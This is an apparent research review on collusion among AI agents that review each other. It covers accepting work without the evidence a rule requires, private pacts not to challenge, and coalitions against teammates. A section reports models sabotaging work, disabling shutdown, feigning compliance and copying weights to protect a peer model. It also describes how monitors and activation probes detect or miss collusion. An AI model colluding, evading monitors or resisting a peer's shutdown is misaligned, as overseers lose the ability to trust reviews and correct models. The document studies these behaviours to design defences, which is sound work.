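Several remedies people use against collusion have obvious AI versions. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe these versions in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* but don't test them.

A company can sanction a colluding agent by lowering its score in training, taking away its tools or memory, or excluding it from valuable work. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement. A penalty for charging more than the market average reduced the collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it. The programs were simple, though, and anyone can observe a price. Penalising B for leniency is much harder when nobody knows which transfers were bad.

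**Leniency for those who report.** Competition authorities often give immunity to the first cartel member to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

The earlier exchange of approvals shows why this can work. Suppose A and B have just approved each other's bad requests, and an audit will catch B with probability 10% and impose a fine of 40. Using the earlier figures with δ at 0.5, future favours are worth 6 to B if the exchange continues. Without leniency, B pays the full 40 after confessing. With leniency, B pays no fine but the exchange ends, so confessing is worth 0. If B trusts A completely, silence is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and B stays silent. But if A will confess first with probability r, silence is worth 6(1 − r) − 40r − 4(1 − r), or 2 − 42r. This is already negative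 when r is 5%, so B does better by confessing.

Agents could exploit this by making false accusations, or by taking turns to collude and confess if reporting earns a reward. Two agents that have drifted into approving each other's work may also not recognize this as collusion, in which case they would have nothing to confess. Tips from outsiders can help. ACFE reports that vendors and customers supplied almost a third of tips about fraud. Suppliers could likewise tell the payment company about missing money, whatever its agents had agreed.

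**Monitoring** is probably the mechanism that carries over best to AI systems, because software can record every message, tool call and change to stored notes. An investigator can also replay an episode with some messages removed to see whether the agents still coordinate, which is impossible with people. The results can still be ambiguous, since two agents with similar training may behave alike without coordinating. Agents may also learn which patterns the monitor looks for.

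**Rotation.** Agencies rotate their inspectors partly to keep them from adopting the outlook of the firms they inspect. Fraud data offer weak support for this. Accounting Today (2026) reports that median losses in the latest edition of ACFE's fraud report rose with the fraudster's length of employment, reaching $200,000 for those with more than ten years at their organisation. But most of the fraudsters had been there for less than five years, and long-serving employees also tend to have more access. AI agents are easy to rotate, but a new reviewer that works from its predecessor's notes may pick up the same habits.

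### Copies, resets and shared models

Human sanctions rely on the offender remaining the same person, but a developer can relaunch a penalised agent with a new name and slightly different parameters. If a new identity costs 1 unit, a penalty of 40 units on the old one deters no more than a penalty of 1 unit would.

Törnberg (*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, 2026) therefore proposes holding the people or organisations that operate the agents responsible, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. This seems right for markets where many companies' agents meet. It matters less inside the payment company, which controls the identities of its own agents. The company can even benefit from copying, for example by testing a copy of B on a thousand fake invoices while B continues to work.

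Memory resets make exchanges of favours harder to sustain, but the farmers' reason for helping the merchants also depended on the future. An agent whose δ is zero has no self-interested reason to defend another agent's role, so its designers would have to train it to do so or make the refusal automatic.

A shared model has the most surprising effect. Suppose two agents each notice 80% of breaches:

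| | At least one notices | Both notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent agents | 96% | 64% |
| Copies that notice the same breaches | 80% | 80% |

Independent agents are better when one veto is enough to stop a payment. But when resistance works only if both agents join in, as in Weingast's model, copies are better because they recognise the same breaches and can expect each other to act. A public alarm could give independent agents both advantages. If either could raise it and the other accepted the evidence, both would act on up to 96% of breaches. Copies also lose their advantage if the agent breaking the rule is another copy, since all of them might find the same excuse convincing.

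Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. He also recommends recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'. He warns that institutions designed for people may not work for AI agents, and proposes testing such institutions by giving matched groups of agents the same task under different rules, which is impossible with countries.

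## Experiments in which agents check each other's work over time

Researchers have started to run matched comparisons of this kind, mostly with pairs of agents. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had two agents review each other's work repeatedly, and most pairs ended up approving work without the evidence they were supposed to require. Two later studies used the same setup to find out what keeps this behaviour going and whether training can prevent it.

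### A rule that nobody could follow

The game lasts ten episodes, and both agents remember everything that happened in earlier ones. In each episode, each agent first does its own task, which may be looking for a bug in code, extracting records or searching a database. The agents then exchange messages about their work, and each submits a verdict of ACCEPT or REJECT on the other's work.

An agent was allowed to accept only if it had received its partner's complete log of every tool call and its result, not a summary. But each agent could send only five messages of up to 200 characters per episode, or 1,000 characters in total. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an account of the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. So the complete log never arrived, and the rule always required REJECT.

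Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, regardless of what evidence the reviewer had. The software tells each agent whether its verdict was right. The agent then writes a private note about what it has learned, which it can read in later episodes.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions, which were to maximise total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". The policy therefore took priority over reward in the instructions, but the software did not enforce it, and an agent could accept at any time.

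The payment company could create the same conflict by accident. Suppose it tells B to approve a transfer only after reading the full purchase records, but its message system cuts off every file after the first page. It also lowers B's score whenever B refuses an invoice that later turns out to be genuine. B then has to refuse every transfer and loses points for most of its refusals.

### How often pairs colluded, and by what route

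Shi, Zhang and Yang count an episode as collusive if both agents accept without the log. They tested ten models, and both agents in each pair ran on the same model. According to Luo and colleagues, 93.6% of runs contained at least one collusive episode. Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion became the norm in 79% of runs and that both agents accepted in 66% of all episodes.

The models differed a lot. Luo and colleagues recalculated the rates for ten of the original 50 task sequences, which gives 100 episodes per model:

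| Model | Episodes with collusion | Tasks solved correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

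Rzeczpospolita describes three routes into collusion. In 90% of runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agents agreed openly that the log wouldn't fit and that both should accept to collect the points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually (62.5%) took the risk of accepting and received the points, and its partner then lowered its own standard. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually (68%) decided to ignore the rule without mentioning it to each other. A monitor that searches messages for deals would therefore catch most of Gemini's collusion but miss most of Claude's.

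Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B had written a private note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. One such note reads "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". After a loosening note, an agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. This doesn't prove that the notes cause the switch, since an agent could write one because it has already decided to accept.

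In Luo and colleagues' runs with Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode, so a one-episode test would have found no collusion. The chance that an agent accepted without the log was 30% after the software had marked one rejection as wrong, and 83% after three.

### Why the feedback favours unchecked approval

Suppose the partner's work is correct with probability p and the log hasn't arrived. From its own verdict, an agent expects

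- 10p points if it accepts;
- 10(1 − p) points if it rejects.

Accepting scores higher on average whenever p is above 1/2. In Luo and colleagues' runs, p was about 0.87, so accepting was worth 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. An agent that follows the rule also learns that its verdict was "wrong" in 87% of episodes. The feedback accurately reflects the partner's work, but it doesn't measure whether the agent followed the rule.

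Unlike the checkers in the economic models, each agent here gains by accepting even if its partner never returns the favour.

The obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose an agent now scores 1 for accepting good work and −(1 + λ) for accepting bad work, where λ is the extra penalty. Rejecting good work scores −1 and rejecting bad work scores 1. Accepting without the log is then worth p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting is worth (1 − p) − p. Accepting still pays more if

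p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) > (1 − p) − p,

which simplifies to

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed the right-hand side to make rejecting the better choice:

| Partner's work that is correct | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A more competent partner makes the problem worse, because an agent that accepts blindly is penalized less often. Luo and colleagues also point out that the right penalty depends on p, which varies between tasks and changes as a model learns, and that a very large penalty lets a few rare cases dominate the training signal.

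The differences between models don't test this prediction well. More competent models did collude somewhat more in the table above (correlation about 0.46), but with only ten models this could easily be chance. All ten solved between 82% and 92% of their tasks, so they faced similar incentives. The gap between Gemma's collusion rate of 14% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 85% must come mostly from how the models respond to those incentives.

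Another result suggests that points alone don't explain the behaviour. Rzeczpospolita reports that when Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded agents just for accepting, collusion in Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. An agent that cared only about points would have accepted more. According to the newspaper, the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by the higher goal of judging the work correctly. That seems plausible, because feedback about accuracy gives an agent a reason to treat the log as a formality, while a reward for accepting does not.

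### Collusion as a way out of deadlock

If both agents had obeyed the rule, they would have rejected all the work, including the roughly 87% that was correct. This is a deadlock in the broad sense. With a limit of 1,000 characters, no pair could satisfy both the safety property (no acceptance without the log) and the liveness property (correct work eventually gets accepted), and the agents got work approved by colluding.

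The agents had no legitimate alternative because they couldn't change the rule, send longer messages, or tell a human that the rule was impossible to satisfy. Jing's policy gate avoids part of this problem because it can return "ask" as well as "allow" and "deny". With a similar option, B could report the missing records instead of having to choose between breaking the rule and refusing every invoice.

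The conflict also makes Gemma's low rate hard to interpret. It might reflect a stronger commitment to the rule or just a greater tendency to refuse, so it doesn't show which model would be the better reviewer in a system where the evidence can arrive.

Shi, Zhang and Yang built this conflict on purpose, so the 93.6% measures how often agents collude when the feedback contradicts the rule nearly every time, not how often deployed agents collude.

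### Trying to break the habit

Once two agents have begun to collude, a company could change their incentives, replace one of them or erase their memory. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested these remedies on a shorter version of the game with only code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages.

Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes, then saved their history. This gave 15 histories for each of three models, or 45 in total. Cahyono then resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time, for a total of 1,325 runs including controls. Because the branches start from the same past, differences between them can't come from how the collusion began. The table shows how often both agents accepted after the change:

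| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops silently | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

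**Stopping the reward** did little to reduce collusion in two of the models, even when a notice told the agents it had stopped. One DeepSeek agent wrote "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." By then it apparently treated accepting summaries as the protocol. Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of ten episodes, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion.

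Cahyono also took histories from before the collusion began, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow summaries. In the next episode, 88 of 90 verdicts were ACCEPT, so the agents were not simply repeating their earlier behavior.

**Penalties** of 10 points for each acceptance without the log did not reliably end the collusion either. Even with the penalty, agents score more if both accept than if both reject. If p is 0.87, as in Luo and colleagues' runs, an agent expects 8.7 − 10 = −1.3 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting. But it also earns points when its partner judges its work correctly, so each agent expects 7.4 points per episode if both accept and 2.6 if both reject. An agent that accepts instead of rejecting loses 2.6 points and gains its partner 7.4, so the two can sustain mutual acceptance if their discount factor is at least 2.6/7.4, or about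 0.35.

Alternatively, the agents may not have understood why their scores had fallen. An audit message that named the violation reduced collusion much further in GPT-6-Luna but had only a modest effect on the other two models.

**Replacing one agent** while the reward was off ended the pair's collusion, because the new agent always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference.

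While the reward remained in place, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs when Cahyono replaced one agent, compared with 2 of 15 when both were replaced. The figures for Gemini were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that keeping one experienced agent couldn't speed up collusion. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different model. Rotation would therefore help the payment company less than the model of exchanged favours predicts, because a reviewer that has learned to collude can continue with a new partner.

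**Erasing memory** worked against collusion when Cahyono erased everything, but erasing only part of it often failed. Deleting the agents' private notes left collusion at 66%, 100% and 90%. Deleting past messages ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna and reduced it to 45% in Gemini, but left it at 100% in DeepSeek.

A small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that agents keep colluding after the reward ends mainly because they remember the rewarded period. Agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward was turned off. Those that remembered five stopped gradually as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Six to ten episodes after the reward ended, agents with their full history were still colluding in 72% of episodes.

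**Repairing the channel** so that complete logs could fit also worked. Cahyono planted faulty work in three episodes per history and counted how often the partner accepted it. Agents that had been colluding accepted it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, about as often as agents with no memory of colluding.

These results may exaggerate how persistent collusion usually is. Cahyono saved only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that take longer to start might also stop more easily. Persistence also seems to depend on the task. In a pilot on database searches, again with five GPT-6-Luna histories, announcing the end of the reward cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes (4%), compared with 56% on the code tasks.

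The habit also appears to be fairly narrow. In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if an agent truthfully answered "no". The colluding agents didn't lie in any of their 60 answers, although they had broken the rule by accepting 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log.

### Was this collusion or a sensible adaptation?

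One can object that a reasonable employee would also have used the summary and continued working if the full file couldn't arrive and the summary looked sound. Most of the work was correct, and many agents openly discussed the missing log.

Cahyono accepts part of this, calling the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow, but objects that agents continue to accept summaries after the reward has stopped and with a new partner. This reply is only partly convincing, because the channel was still too small after the reward stopped. If that justified accepting summaries before, it still did afterwards.

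Luo and colleagues provide better evidence against the objection with another version of the game, in which the complete log could be sent. Untrained Qwen3.6-27B agents still accepted work without the log in 47.5% of verdicts. This figure is somewhat too high, because the software required a nearly exact copy and counted a log with changed formatting as missing. A more lenient check still gives 35%. These agents could have followed the rule and got correct work approved, so the impossible rule can't explain what they did.

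This is compatible with Cahyono's result with the repaired channel because the two studies measured different behaviors. Cahyono found that agents almost never accepted faulty work when complete logs could be sent, while Luo and colleagues found that agents often didn't insist on receiving the log before accepting work.

The word "collusion" is also questionable because many of these agents don't seem to depend on each other. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with one they had trained to follow the rule. The untrained agent accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, almost as often as with an untrained partner (72.5%), even though its new partner rarely accepted in return. In Cahyono's experiment, the remaining agents also kept accepting alongside newcomers that always rejected, although less often than before in two of the three models.

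That looks more like two employees separately picking up the same bad habit from a bonus scheme than like a pact. It still meets a broad definition of collusion when the agents adapt to each other, as when GPT-5.6 Luna agents followed a partner's example. Gemini 3.7 Flash's open agreements are collusion in the ordinary sense. The distinction affects which remedies work, because leniency can break up a pact but does little about a habit that each agent would keep on its own.

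### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues tried to remove the habit by training, without changing the game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the more successful choices more likely. The reward for a verdict depended on whether the log had arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
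| Log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores higher than accepting whatever p is, so there is no penalty to adjust as agents become more competent. An agent can do better than rejecting everything by getting the log and judging the work correctly, which earns +1. Software compares the log with the partner's messages to determine whether it arrived, so the agents can't earn the reward by vouching for each other.

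The agents still saw the original points and feedback during the game, and the new reward was used only to update the model in training. Luo and colleagues applied it to messages and private notes as well as verdicts. Calls in which an agent did its own task earned a separate reward for solving it. This separate reward was important because the same model did both the work and the reviewing. After an early stage of training, the model solved 86.7% of its tasks with the separate reward and 80.8% without it.

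They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each, then tested it for ten episodes on unseen task sequences. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0% (one episode in 100). Task success showed no detectable change, at 87.0% before training and 86.5% after, though the confidence interval allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points.

The trained agents still received the discouraging feedback but responded to it differently. After the software marked a rejection as wrong, untrained agents wrote a note loosening the rule 78% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they accepted in the next episode. For trained agents, the figures were 32% and 9%. The improvement also held with a reworded rule and with message limits of 100 and 400 characters, with collusion at 0% to 1.7%, so the model had learned more than the instruction's exact form.

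Even with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. Its partner didn't improve. Training one agent would be enough for the payment company, where B is the only reviewer, but not where two agents must each catch different mistakes in the other's work.

But training also brought the deadlock back. When the log couldn't fit, the trained agents obeyed the rule and rejected 94.5% of the work, although 87% of it was correct.

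This also affects one of the study's more impressive results, the rise in the share of faulty work that agents rejected from 25.0% to 70.4%. That result combines the versions with and without the character limit. With the limit, trained agents rejected nearly everything, including the faulty work. The published rates imply that when the log could be sent, trained agents rejected 13 of 28 faulty pieces of work and untrained agents rejected 8 of 26, a difference that chance could easily explain. The training clearly made agents follow the procedure more closely, but there is little evidence that it made them better at finding mistakes.

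If the payment company found this problem, it should first make sure B can receive the full purchase records. Training would then help against shortcuts that agents take even when the evidence is available. The company would also need a rule that software can check, such as "approve only after the complete records have arrived" rather than "approve only if the invoice looks genuine."

All three studies use the same game and only two agents at a time, so they confirm each other less independently than studies with different designs would. Larger groups could be more vulnerable because agents can also copy shortcuts from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 94% of agents broke a rule after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

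## Experiments on coalitions, enforced rules and detection

Collusion between two agents requires both to take part, but in a larger group, a few agents can work together against the others without them noticing. Researchers have set up such coalitions in team tasks, games and simulated markets, and have tested ways to restrain and detect them.

### Planning to collude without doing it

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents in a cooperative team would form a coalition if they had the opportunity. In one task, the agents discuss how to divide up software tickets, then each claims one ticket or none. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours. The team scores more for finishing many important tickets, and less if agents take on work that suits them badly or claim the same ticket.

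The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the team. In the control runs, all agents shared one public channel.

Nakamura and colleagues measured harm using each agent's regret, which is the reward it could have had from its best option, given what the others chose, minus the reward it got. If the two agents with the private channel each have a regret of 1 point and the others each have a regret of 4, the pair's advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. A separate model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

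Across 19 models, the private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but this change was not distinguishable from zero (−0.52 to 1.19). The agents' messages looked more collusive, but their choices did not reliably favour the pair, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

They also report that the pair gained some advantage in 11 of the 19 models. That isn't good evidence of collusion, because if the channel did nothing, about half the models would still show a gain by luck, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the pair gained an advantage in 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

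In a test of GPT-4.1-mini with 50 scenarios instead of 10, an unprompted pair did gain an advantage (2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model after it had already shown a large effect.

Even the messages may be more innocent than the ratings suggest. Ratings rose by an average of half a point, on a scale where 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. As an example of unprompted collusion, Nakamura and colleagues give a private message in which an agent names the ticket it wants and suggests avoiding duplicates. The team needed its members to do this, although ideally in public. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra talk.

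The damage a coalition could do depended on what its members controlled. In a hospital task, most agents ran departments and one distributed supplies. The researchers told some coalitions to lower the whole system's result, even if their own results suffered. Ordinary teams had a normalised regret of 0.04 to 0.09. Coalitions that included the supply agent raised it to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of department agents raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models, but only to 0.07 with Kimi-K2. AuthorityLens similarly assesses a group of agents by what it can bring about rather than by its size.

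### Accepting an unfair tool

The ticket task gave agents a private channel automatically, but in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents choose whether to accept a secret tool. They offered one of four players either a private channel or a set of strategic hints, and told that player that the tool was unfair to the others. A player that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. Refusing carried no penalty.

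Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but their refusals depended on the wording of the offer. The table shows how often five of the models accepted the private channel:

| Model | Offer says it is unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
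| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. A safety test that labels the tool as unfair could therefore wrongly pass a model, because someone who wants two agents to collude has no reason to include the label.

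Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals are also hard to attribute entirely to a concern for fairness, because it refused even the fair tools Zeng and Rudzicz offered, which every player could use. Qwen2.5-72B accepted all the fair tools, so its refusals did distinguish between fair and unfair offers.

Some of this behaviour may reflect the fact that the agents were playing a game. The instructions told them to maximise survival and points, and the offer appeared to come from the game's designer. Both features affected some models. Without the instruction to maximise, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the private channel. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, its acceptance of the channel fell to 52%. But all eight open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, accepted as often without the instruction to maximise as with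 it.

Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, use the tools. In one game, Liar's Bar, players place cards face down, say what the cards are, and may challenge the previous player's claim. Challenging is the game's form of review. With the private channel, the colluders' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their private messages contained a pact not to challenge each other.

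Here the agents carried out what they planned, unlike most of the unprompted pairs in the ticket task. A pact not to challenge is easy to keep because each partner only has to refrain from acting. Approving a bad transfer would be about as easy for agent B. The hints are weaker evidence because they included advice not to challenge partners, and agents that stopped challenging may just have been following it.

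### Protecting another model from shutdown

A reviewer may also protect the agent it reviews without any agreement between them. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested models whose instructions, if followed, would lead to another model's shutdown. Every model, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect the other model. The models put deliberate errors in their work, disabled the shutdown, pretended to comply, or copied the other model's parameters elsewhere.

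The rates varied by model and method. According to Gizmodo's *LLMs will protect each other if threatened, study finds*, Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown 99.7% of the time when it had a good relationship with the other model. Without such a relationship, models protected a peer less often, but some still did. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up to the original study, reproduces the behaviour in the coding agents Gemini CLI and OpenCode, so it isn't limited to the original test environment.

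*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on the small model OLMo-3-7B, compared versions of the model from successive stages of its later training. The tendency to protect peers stayed almost equally strong across versions, but the kind of misbehaviour changed. This suggests that the final stages of training neither created nor removed the tendency in that model.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that many companies are starting to have one agent supervise and assess another. In Tirole's model, a reviewer stays silent about another agent's misconduct only if that agent makes silence worthwhile. A reviewer inclined to protect the other agent might stay silent without any reward, so blocking side payments would not help. Rotating reviewers might not help much either if some of them protect agents they have never worked with.

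In these experiments, however, the other model faced shutdown, which is much more drastic than a lower score, so they don't show that B would hide A's mistakes to spare it an ordinary penalty. The payment company could also reduce the problem by asking B only whether a transfer matches the purchase records, without telling B what will happen to A.

### Whether mixing models helps

Using different models is often recommended to guard against both shared error and collusion. Most of the evidence on collusion comes from simulated markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents running on DeepSeek-R1 sell competing products. Each agent set a price in every period and then saw its own sales and profit. Prices above the competitive level indicate collusion, even if the sellers never discuss prices.

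| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| An agent and a simple learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The experiments controlled patience through the prompt, which specified how far ahead an agent should maximise its profit. Theory predicts that unequal patience will weaken collusion, because the less patient partner determines whether it lasts. In the earlier exchange of approvals, each agent needed a discount factor of at least 0.4, so a pair with factors of 0.9 and 0.2 would fail even though their average is 0.55. Unequal data also weakens collusion, because a seller can't punish price cuts it can't see.

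The difference in model size barely affected prices. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, and they eventually reached the high price, though it took them longer. Three agents raised prices more than two did. Part of this difference may reflect a lower competitive price with three sellers, which would make the same actual price look like a larger markup.

Keppo and colleagues' results don't directly show what would happen if the payment company ran A and B on models from different developers, because the simple learning program differed much more from a language model than one language model does from another. In Cahyono's reviewing game, newcomers running on other models usually joined the collusion while the reward continued.

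The models' partner choices in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment suggest that a different model can help prevent collusion when it refuses to take part. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers produced an alliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose GPT-4.1, which accepted, and 97% of Gemini's offers produced an alliance. Claude's protection might not hold if the invitation were less candid, since it accepted the hints 49% of the time under neutral wording.

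### Fines, written rules and public records

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and enforced rules in another simulated market. Two sellers each decided how much of two products to make, and higher output lowered the price. The sellers could collude by dividing the market, each mostly leaving one product to the other.

The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs in each:

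- **No rule.** The agents just tried to maximise profit.
- **A stated rule.** Each prompt contained a written constitution that forbade collusion and market division.
- **An enforced system.** Software looked for signs of market division in the public sales data. It could warn a seller, then fine it, then suspend it. A seller could return to good standing by changing its behaviour.

The software could apply only the sanctions listed in a public rulebook, and it recorded every action in a log that nobody could edit. It did not change how much the sellers chose to produce. In three pairs, both sellers used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three other pairs each combined two of these models.

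The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more specialised and concentrated production was than it would be among non-colluding sellers. With no rule, the average grade was 3.1 and half the runs (45) were severe. The enforced system reduced the average to 1.8 and the number of severe runs to 5 (5.6%). The stated rule produced no reliable improvement.

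As in the earlier audit calculations, the expected sanctions have to outweigh the gain from colluding. But the fines may not have caused the whole improvement, because the enforced system also sent each seller a notice every round with its status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover. Such messages can have a large effect, as the audit message did on GPT-6-Luna in Cahyono's experiment. Testing the notices without fines would help separate the two effects.

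The grades also measure the same kind of market division that the software punished. They don't measure prices, so a lower grade doesn't prove that buyers were better off.

Prompts can sometimes work, even though the stated rule failed. Keppo and colleagues found that pricing agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. The wording and the profit at stake may both affect whether agents follow an instruction, so a designer can't assume it will work without testing it.

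More importantly, competing sellers don't have separated roles, since neither reviews the other. Anyone can also see how much each seller produces, while lenient approvals in the payment company are much harder to spot. The same sanctions would therefore probably deter them less.

Making private deals public may be easier than setting the right fine. Nakamura and colleagues told two GPT-5.4-mini agents in the ticket task to maximise their joint reward, then added a monitor that read their private channel and reported any deal to the whole team. Over 40 paired scenarios, the pair's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, although the interval for the reduction is wide (0.71 to 6.06).

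They also tested a defence against false claims in a meeting-scheduling task, where colluding agents claimed that a colleague was unavailable. Without a check, other agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases. When all agents could see the colleague's real calendar, none believed it in any of 40 cases, even though the colluders sent about as many messages as before.

### Detecting collusion before a decision

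A monitor can't detect a deal made in a channel it can't see, and agents can coordinate without leaving noticeable traces in their messages. Some researchers have therefore looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. A probe is a small statistical classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers.

Probes appeared to tell colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly on NARCBench, a benchmark that Rose and colleagues published in 2026. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reused the benchmark's 50 scenarios with stricter tests and found that much of this success was misleading.

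In their version, a committee of three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B discusses a case for four rounds and then votes between two options, one of which is supported by the evidence. One or more agents receive a secret instruction to steer the committee towards the other option. If there is more than one such agent, they also get a private channel. The monitor has access to the public messages and every agent's activations, but not to the secret instructions or the private channel.

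Mohsin and Rahman measured how many of 1,000 collusion attempts each monitor caught before the vote. They set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged about 1% of 1,900 collusion-free episodes.

| Monitor | What it uses | Attempts caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier based on stated positions | Public messages | 5% |
| NARCBench probe | Activations | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | Public messages | 10% |
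| Classifier based on word counts | Public messages | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | Activations | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as negative examples | Activations | 86% |

The high figure of 86% depends heavily on whether the secret instruction is in the agent's context, the text the model processes as it writes. Mohsin and Rahman identify this dependence as one of three pitfalls in evaluating such monitors.

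**Collusion is easier to detect after the vote.** NARCBench scores a conversation after the vote, when a rule that flags any committee with a vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a colluding case a higher score than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the vote, the rule has no votes to check and catches no attempts. The AUROC of language models acting as judges was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

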